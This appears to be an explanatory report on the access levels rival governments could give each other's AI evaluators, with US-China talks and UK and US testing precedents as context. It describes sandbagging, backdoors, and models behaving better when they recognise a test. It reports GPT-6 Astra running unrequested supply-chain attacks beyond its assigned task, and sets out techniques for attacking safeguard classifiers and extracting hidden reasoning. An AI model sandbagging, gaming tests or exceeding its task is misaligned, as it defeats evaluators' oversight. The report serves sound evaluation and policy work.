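# Levels of Model Access That Rival Governments Could Grant Each Other's AI Evaluators

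## What access to an AI model means, and where US–China talks on testing stand

How much a government can learn from testing an AI model it did not build depends on the access the developer gives its testers. They may see only the model's answers, or they may also be able to train the model further, inspect the computation behind an answer, or hold a complete copy. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government testing bodies, work with AI companies on terms like these. Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced any such arrangement with the other. But the two governments opened official talks on AI in 2026, and by November the American side expected the talks to cover testing advanced models before release.

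Testing an AI model across borders involves two governments. The granting government is the one whose law binds the developer, and the evaluating government is the one whose testers want access to the model.

### Models, weights and tests

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots is a very large calculation that takes in text and predicts the text that follows. Its abilities lie in its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training to improve those predictions. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model without its maker's involvement. Companies that sell a model's services therefore tend to keep the weights on their own servers and give customers an interface, through which the customer's software sends a prompt and receives an answer. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and their models are called open-weight models.

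The levels of access correspond roughly to steps in the model's calculation. The model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of one. It passes the prompt through many layers of arithmetic, which produce intermediate values called activations. The last layer gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. For a token i with score z_i, the probability is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. The software then uses these probabilities to draw one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An ordinary customer sees only the drawn tokens.

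Developers add safeguards to prevent harmful use. Some are built into the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Others are separate from it, such as classifiers, which are smaller programs that screen prompts and answers. For testing, a developer may supply a reduced-safeguard version, with refusals or filters weakened or removed. Testers call a model without the refusal training "helpful-only".

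A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give real help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or could escape its operators' control. Testers set it tasks and score the results. A high score is fairly good evidence of the ability, but a low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, its safeguards may have made it refuse, or the testers may have failed to draw the ability out. Trying to bring out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools or further training, is called elicitation, and much of the case for deeper access is that it allows better elicitation. A model may also sandbag, or score below its real ability, either because someone trained it to or by its own choice. Sandbagging is a greater concern than usual between rivals, since the developer and the government granting access might both benefit if the model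 looks harmless.

### Four levels of access, plus information and time

Access to the model itself comes in four levels.

- Query access, or black-box access, lets testers send prompts through an interface and read the answers, with no view of the inside. It also lets them collect answers in bulk, and a rival could train its own model on those answers to copy the original's abilities (distillation).
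- Fine-tuning access lets testers have the model trained further on data they choose, usually on the developer's machines. This can bring out abilities that prompting misses.
- Internals access lets them read or change what the model computes on the way to an answer: activations, token probabilities, and gradients, which measure how much a small change in each internal number would shift a chosen result.
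- Weight access, in its full form, gives the evaluator a copy of the weights on its own premises. Weaker forms leave the copy with the developer or on a guarded machine, for instance one with a secure enclave, a sealed area of a processor that runs code on data which the machine's owner cannot read.

Testers also need information about the model and time to test it, which *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats as separate dimensions of access. The information covers what went into the training data, how the developer has set the model up for customers, what its internal tests found and which safeguards it uses. Testers often have very little time. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign in connection with the EU's AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate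 for most evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

More access along one dimension only partly makes up for less along another. Token probabilities give steadier estimates from fewer runs, which helps a tester who is short of time. But a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger, is still very hard to find from prompts alone, even with the full training data.

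Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels AL1 to AL3 and match each to a standard in the EU Code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, including the model's written reasoning; helpful-only versions; versions saved during training; a switch for the filters | Minimal, such as the developer's standing instructions to the model and a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
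| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the software draws tokens, token probabilities, filter responses | Substantial, such as tool settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | All of AL2, plus full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss function, full access to the filters | Comprehensive, such as a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

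The four-level division puts all fine-tuning in one level, but Charnock and colleagues split it by what the evaluator controls. Training on the evaluator's own data is grey-box access, meaning limited access to the inside of the model, and belongs to AL2. Training with the evaluator's own loss function, the formula that defines what counts as an error and so determines how the weights change, is white-box access and belongs to AL3. They split access to the model's internals in a similar way, with token probabilities in AL2 and gradients in AL3. None of their levels includes a copy of the weights, and even AL3 access can run through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

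Access to helpful-only models, by contrast, starts at the lowest level, AL1. That level is therefore not necessarily the safest to grant, because a tester with only a prompt box could ask an unguarded model for help with a real cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues treat that as an extreme case. They also think outside testers are unlikely to leak information, and that developers can manage the risk through interfaces, non-disclosure agreements and audit trails. That seems reasonable for evaluators who depend on the developer's goodwill and answer to the same courts, but it does not apply to a rival state's testers, who work for the party that the developer's security team is trying to keep out. The levels are useful as a vocabulary, but the paper's view that AL2 is "clearly within reach" concerns companies and the evaluators they choose.

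The scheme is also based on public information from before January 2026, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that actual access may differ. As of then, they had found no case of an outside evaluator trying white-box methods on a closed model.

### Why rivals might test each other's models

A government's most obvious motive for testing a rival's models is defence. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and Washington's lead official on relations with China, has called Chinese models "dangerous" and tied them to cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. A government that believes this would want to know what the next Chinese model can do, preferably before its release. Another motive is intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that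 former officials think even talks on AI safety give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Hands-on testing would presumably reveal more, which also gives the other side a reason to refuse it.

When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, American testers can download them without permission and work at the deepest level of access. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping has urged other countries to use open-source AI. Permission matters for closed models, and for any model in the weeks before its release.

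A government's reasons for granting access are less obvious. Charnock and colleagues argue that outside testing strengthens trust in a developer's safety claims because the tester has no clear conflict of interest. A rival does have one, but it would gain from finding fault, so its finding that a model is safe would persuade third countries more than the developer's own word. Outside testers also catch faults that the developer has missed, although a rival might conceal the faults it finds and exploit them. The strongest reason may be reciprocity, since a government that wants to test its rival's models will probably have to let the rival test its own.

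Another reason to talk is the fear of misreading each other. Bessent has said that the AI dialogue with China should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". If each side overestimates what the other has built, each has a reason to hurry. Talking doesn't require goodwill. In a conversation that Brookings, the Washington think tank, published about its unofficial AI dialogue with Tsinghua University, a speaker named Edelman described the setting as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest".

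### The official talks

The two governments had tried talks once before, when their officials met on 14 May 2024. China-US Focus reported that the meeting ended without concrete decisions, deliverables or a joint statement. Talks then froze for about two years.

President Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 ended it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental AI dialogue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy. Bessent ranked the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements. Both governments worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

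The talks began in September, within the trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI at the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Given the 2024 meeting, "first" must mean the first within that channel. Around the same time, Bessent announced a US proposal for a mechanism through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. He said he wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026).

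The two governments agreed to the proposal during Xi's state visit to Washington. On 25 September the White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due by November. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported both the announcement and Trump's remark before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is". According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, the text gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

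Testing entered the public agenda on 10 November, when Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. In prepared remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and promised that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

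Bessent's sentence is about sharing methods. Testers would exchange documents and experience on how to write a test for help with a biological weapon, how much effort to put into elicitation, and what score should delay a release. Each government would then apply what it learned to models at home, so it could do everything in Bessent's sentence without granting the other even query access. Neither would find out what the other's unreleased models can do. Sharing methods still carries risk, since Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed test records can expose hazardous information about pathogens or weak points in safeguards.

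On Charnock and colleagues' scale, the two countries would still be below AL1, in the category "no external access before deployment". Testers in this category work with whatever the developer has put on the market. Safeguards can then hide the model's full capabilities, limits on the number of prompts may prevent statistically sound results, and testers discover any dangerous ability only after release.

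Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report. When NBC asked what minimal guardrails would involve, he said the two had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. He had told the leaders at the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

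None of these accounts lists pre-release testing among the summit's results or describes a separate session of the Super Intelligence Dialogue. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. The presidents were next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

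## What the UK and US testing institutes get from AI companies

The closest precedent for access beyond Bessent's exchange of methods is the arrangement American AI companies have had with UK AISI and CAISI since 2024. The companies let the two institutes test models before release, mostly through query access and often with safeguards weakened. Test periods have been short, and the institutes have not always published how long they lasted. The US government has not said publicly whether any agreement includes access to the weights.

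### The first tests, in 2024

The UK institute, then named the AI Safety Institute, started first. In June 2024 it tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with the US AI Safety Institute. An online commentary, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, infers that the UK testers had the shallowest possible access, reasoning that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. Anthropic had also described its techniques for getting past the model's refusals as internal research. The inference relies on what Anthropic didn't say, but the two institutes described a similar arrangement when they reported on their next tests.

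In August 2024 the US institute announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The UK and US institutes then ran two joint tests, and both planned longer studies after release under their agreements with the companies.

The first joint test covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The testers' software sent the model a prompt containing a task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replied with its reasoning and a proposed next action. The software carried out the action on an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record and sent a new prompt (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). This procedure requires only query access.

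The institutes ran separate tests in four domains: biology, cyberattack skills, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. In biology, the US institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, the model scored well below human experts on everything except reading tables, but with tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The result depended heavily on how the testers set the model up. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings, so the public record of the testing is incomplete even though the two countries are close allies.

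The two institutes had a "limited period of access", and their account of the method does not give the number of days. They expected users with more time to find other ways to improve the model's performance and get around its safeguards. They also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, which could have lowered scores. They warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release.

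The second joint test was of OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. The institutes again tested the model by sending prompts and reading answers. They again had a limited period, but did not state how many days in their account of the method. In their report on Sonnet, they described answers that began with a "chain of thought", the model's written reasoning. In the report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote only that they received the model's output, so it is unclear whether they saw o1's reasoning.

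The UK and US institutes tested o1 in three domains but did not test its safeguards, possibly because the version they received lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release. That version also often made errors in calling tools and formatting its output, so the testers had to adjust their prompts and add simple ways of recovering from mistakes. They cautioned that a version better suited to tools might score higher.

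On the easier of two levels of cyber challenge, which the UK institute labelled "technical non-expert", o1 solved 79% of tasks within ten attempts, while the best comparison model solved 90%. Either o1 was weaker at these tasks or the early version tested was faulty, and an outside tester with query access can't easily tell which.

In its cyber tests, the US institute gave o1 40 challenges from hacking competitions, with ten attempts at each and up to 100 messages per attempt. A full run could take 40,000 messages, so the testers needed a generous allowance of prompts. The model solved 45% of the challenges at least once, and 35% of all its attempts succeeded. It therefore solved 18 of the 40 challenges, on average in nearly eight attempts out of ten, and never solved the other 22. More attempts of the same kind would probably have added little. Any extra testing time would have been better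 spent on elicitation, with better prompts and tools or a repaired version of the model.

Staff from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also read records of o1's attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. So a company that let the US institute test its model was already showing the model's behaviour to an intelligence agency.

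### The 2026 agreements and the question of the weights

The US institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the Trump administration's priorities.

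The fullest public account is NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It covers tests before release, assessments after release and joint research. Developers "frequently" provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government specialists that CAISI convenes.

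NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The figure seems to include evaluations done after release, so it doesn't show how many models companies shared before release.

NIST's announcement does not mention the weights. The only clue is that the agreements "support testing in classified environments". Testers' questions go to the machines running the model, so those machines must be approved for classified material if the questions are classified. A copy of the weights would then probably have to be on those machines, but the government would not necessarily have custody of it. Cleared staff from the developer or a cloud company could manage the copy while government testers used only an interface.

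It is also unclear how often classified testing takes place. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the companies' models would undergo classified testing, which goes further than NIST's wording. NIST describes the centre's own role as leading unclassified evaluations and coordinating with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies.

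In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump asked companies to voluntarily give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft had set 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The NSA, CISA and NIST were to build a classified benchmark to decide which models the request covers.

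The American maximum of 30 days contains 20 to 22 business days, so a company that used all of it would just meet the EU Code's minimum of 20. The draft's 90 days would have allowed more than 60 business days.

The order also affects which other governments see a model early. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", and companies may work with the government to choose those partners. The government's access is subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, among others.

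Outsiders can't see how the scheme works in practice. The White House finished the testing framework by early August and kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose that a review took place, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its GPT-6 Astra model.

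By 12 October 2026 the US government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Reuters relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, quoted two former officials as saying that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its annual budget was $10 million, about an eighth of the UK institute's.

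According to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's access still rests on voluntary agreements. The new name therefore did not give it a legal right to test anything. But the changes matter to a foreign government considering an exchange, because that government would be dealing with an office close to the president, and the office's findings might never become public.

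### What UK AISI has had since 2024

The UK institute, now the AI Security Institute, also depends on companies to grant access voluntarily. Its work since 2024 shows that they have sometimes let it do more than send prompts to a model.

Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the institutes tested them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. The testers attacked the classifiers and found weaknesses, and Anthropic used the findings to improve the classifiers. The testers needed to study the safeguard itself, and a list of working attacks on it would be as useful to an attacker as to the company.

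OpenAI disabled its cyber classifiers for UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra before release in September 2026. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an attack through the target's software suppliers that nobody had requested, against targets outside its assigned task. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. An active filter might have blocked some of these attacks and hidden the behaviour. AL1 access, which doesn't include the model's internals, was enough to find it.

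The institutes have been limited more by time than by depth of access. They had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example. A company usually has a near-final model only shortly before it wants to sell it, and each extra week of testing delays the sale. Because companies grant access voluntarily, the institutes have little leverage to get more time.

In September 2026 UK AISI lost some of its early access. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the UK institute first, though it gave access to similar American organisations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time UK AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that by 25 September Anthropic had declined to submit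 a model for the second time in a month.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, explaining, "Because they're American companies."

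The official also said this had been US policy for every new frontier model. Astra's handling is consistent with that, since OpenAI submitted it for US review and the UK also tested it. The order was the reverse in June 2024, when the UK tested first and passed its results to Washington. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to Mythos 5.1 to more partners, including foreign ones.

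In 2026 the American government showed that it could interrupt a company's arrangement with a foreign testing body by making a request, even when the testers belonged to a close ally. Until then, the arrangement had seemed to concern only the company and the testers. This may be the most useful part of the precedent for rival governments.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Some private evaluators are now getting much deeper access than published accounts describe for either government. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company with "employee-like access" (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*).

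OpenAI named its first four evaluators in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they may receive, depending on the job:

- model checkpoints, which are versions saved during training
- source code
- training and evaluation data
- the systems that monitor models in use
- conversations with the researchers and engineers who did the work

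Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models during training. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, so its work may well involve internals access.

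OpenAI chose these firms and decides what each evaluation needs. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. METR and the others may still report bluntly, but they have access only if a company grants it. None of the four is a government testing body.

The White House accord adds external auditors, whom the companies choose and pay. Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the voluntary commitments on 29 September. Administration officials and the signers agreed on dates on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee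 of its board review its compliance. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls without necessarily testing what its models can do.

### The conditions behind this access, and which ones rivals lack

The companies gave this access under conditions that the United States and China mostly don't share. The right-hand column of the table is an inference.

| Condition | How it works in the UK and US cases | Between the US and China |
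|---|---|---|
| Shared law | CAISI and the American companies answer to the same courts. UK AISI and those companies do not | Missing |
| Contracts | Both institutes have agreements with Anthropic, and the June order adds confidentiality and intellectual property protections | Possible to write, hard to enforce |
| Security clearance | Cleared US staff can take part in classified testing | Missing |
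| Alliance | The two institutes ran joint tests and shared results | Missing |
| Commercial interest | Companies learn about weaknesses and gain public trust | Weak |
| The home government's consent | Washington can ask companies to hold models back, even from allies | Neither government has announced any |

Shared law helps, but access can work without it. UK AISI tested American models for two years with contracts, an alliance and the companies' own interest in the results. All three were still in place in September 2026, when Washington's request put the institute's access on hold. The home government's consent therefore also appears to be necessary. A rival's evaluators would need that consent to be explicit and given in advance.

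Companies would also have weaker commercial reasons to take part if the tester came from a rival state. Microsoft described its work with CAISI as necessary for building trust in advanced AI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Anthropic benefited when government testers told it about weaknesses they had found in its classifiers, but a rival's testers might not share their findings.

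The Chinese side would have a similar worry about CAISI. NIST tasks the centre with assessing "adversary" AI systems for hidden backdoors and malign foreign influence, and with working with the intelligence agencies. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed tracking strategic competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries among the centre's focus areas. A Chinese developer would have to assume that anything it showed CAISI's testers could reach the US military. CAISI already assesses Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek's and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

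Most of the conditions in the table don't apply to open-weight models. In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes jointly tested one, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. According to NIST, they ran public tests of mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual knowledge, met weekly, and recorded their settings so they could compare methods. They weren't looking for new results about the model. The exercise required no developer secrets, security clearances or early access, and rival governments could copy it on the same terms.

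## Query access: sending prompts and reading answers

With query access, which the UK and US institutes have mostly used, the tester controls only the text sent to the model. The developer runs the model on its own machines and controls everything else, including which version of the model answers and which filters screen the prompts and answers.

### Five variants

Several quite different arrangements fit this definition.

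- The public product is what any customer can buy, with refusal training, filters and limits on the number of prompts.
- A pre-release version may differ from what the company finally sells, because developers can change a model a lot in its last weeks.
- A reduced-safeguard version answers questions that the public model refuses.
- Visible chain of thought shows the model's written reasoning as well as its answer. It can reveal a refusal that looks like a mistake, or a dangerous plan behind a harmless answer.
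- Testing with filters on shows what an ordinary user could get from the product, and testing with filters off shows what the model itself can do. Testers need both to work out how much protection the filters give.

A developer can combine these options. Giving a tester an unreleased model with no refusal training, no filters and its full reasoning visible would still count as query access. An agreement between rivals that promised only "query access" would therefore leave most of the important terms open.

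### A paid account and a government test account

Suppose a Chinese government tester wants to know how much an American model could help with a cyberattack, but has no agreement with the developer. The obvious route is to buy an account, but Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. OpenAI forbids direct use from China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in countries where it operates. The Taiwanese article *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI and Google confirmed in July 2026 that they served the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The US Defense Department lists all three parent companies as linked to the Chinese military. US rules already blocked direct access to a few of the most advanced models.

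A paid account would therefore be available for some models, probably through a company rather than a ministry. It would give the tester the public product, with its safeguards on. The tester might get worse answers than other customers if the company suspected it of copying the model. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) advises companies to "subtly alter responses" in such cases. Providers can also limit the depth of the model's reasoning or move the customer to a weaker model without notice, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

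The warning signs include round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, and coordinated activity across accounts. An automated evaluation could easily show the first two, because its software may send thousands of similar prompts day and night from a new account, all aimed at one narrow skill. A low score might then reflect the company's countermeasures rather than the model's ability, and the tester would have no way of knowing.

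An American tester with an ordinary account at a Chinese company could have the opposite problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claims that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, including almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to some customers who used outside coding tools. If this is true, an evaluator who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service may have been scoring Claude. When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, American testers can avoid the problem by running the model themselves.

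A government test account solves some of these problems. The agreement can specify the version, the safeguards and the dates, and the testers have someone to contact when the model's tool use breaks, as it did with o1. But the developer knows which traffic comes from the government, and a dishonest one could send it to a safer model. Once the model is on sale, the evaluator could check for this by sending the same harmless prompts through the test account and an ordinary one. A large difference in the answers would suggest different models. This check isn't possible before release, when testing matters most, because there is no ordinary account to compare with.

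### What the answers can prove

A success shows that the model has an ability, whatever the developer has claimed. The main caveat is memorisation, since a model that saw the test in training can score well without the underlying skill. The developer can also check a success without trusting the evaluator. The evaluator can hand over the prompt and transcript, and the developer can rerun the prompt to see whether the result recurs.

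Failures are much weaker evidence. Charnock and colleagues explain that a tester can sample only a tiny part of all possible prompts, so the result depends on which elicitation techniques the tester uses. For example, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that telling language models to "think step by step" significantly improved their performance on many tasks. Testers who didn't know the phrase would have underrated those models.

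In a more hostile example, Anthropic describes a lab that tried to extract Claude's hidden reasoning by sending more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. The vast majority failed, but the lab used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. A tester who had stopped after a few hundred attempts could reasonably have reported that the protection held.

Backdoors and sandbagging may escape any practical number of prompts, although researchers have had some success in exposing sandbagging by training the model further.

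### The arithmetic of a clean test

Testers can put a number on the remaining doubt if they are willing to make some assumptions. Suppose a model misbehaves with a fixed probability p each time it receives a certain kind of prompt, and that the attempts are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

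p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean samples, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such tests would come out clean.

A rate of 0.1% may sound small, but a service that handled a million such requests a day could fail 1,000 times daily.

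The same formula applies to abilities that testers didn't find. o1 failed one cyber challenge in all ten attempts, so by this formula its true success rate on that challenge could be as high as 26%. The 3/n shortcut gives 30% because it is less accurate for small n. A 26% success rate would be enough for an attacker who can retry all day.

Stronger assurance requires many more prompts, especially when each attempt is a long task in which the model uses tools. The last column below uses the US institute's limit of 100 messages per attempt.

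| Clean attempts | Failure rate still possible | Messages if each attempt takes one | Messages if each attempt takes 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 300 | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 3 million |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 3 million | 300 million |

All of this assumes that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use, which they often don't. Real users write in other languages and hold long conversations, and attackers search for a prompt that works and then reuse it. The samples also have to be independent. If testers send 30 prompts 100 times each, they learn very little about how the model responds to other prompts.

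The bound also fails if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rates of deception might have reflected awareness of the test. In that case, 3,000 clean answers would show how the model behaves when tested but would not limit the rate in ordinary use. Between rivals, the developer might also recognise the tester. Sending more prompts doesn't help with any of these problems.

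### What the evaluator could take: distillation

Even query access, the shallowest level, gives the evaluator answers that could be used for distillation. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

American companies made that accusation repeatedly in 2026. In February, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to harvest answers, according to Just Security. On 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges in just over six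 weeks. Its September report gave even larger figures.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude, as claimed by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
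| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

The June figure for Alibaba overlaps with the later one, so the two can't be added.

The US government joined in on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting "billions of tokens" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

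Large-scale harvesting probably took place, but the claim that Chinese progress depends on it has much less support. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies, but it published only totals and examples, not the underlying records. It also competes with the accused companies and uses the accusations to argue for US export controls on chips. The agencies' advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, months after R1 came out. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of the disclosures measures how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector as a whole.

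The record contains little from the Chinese companies. None of the three accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Alibaba has brought a legal challenge to its place on the Defense Department's list, which is a separate matter.

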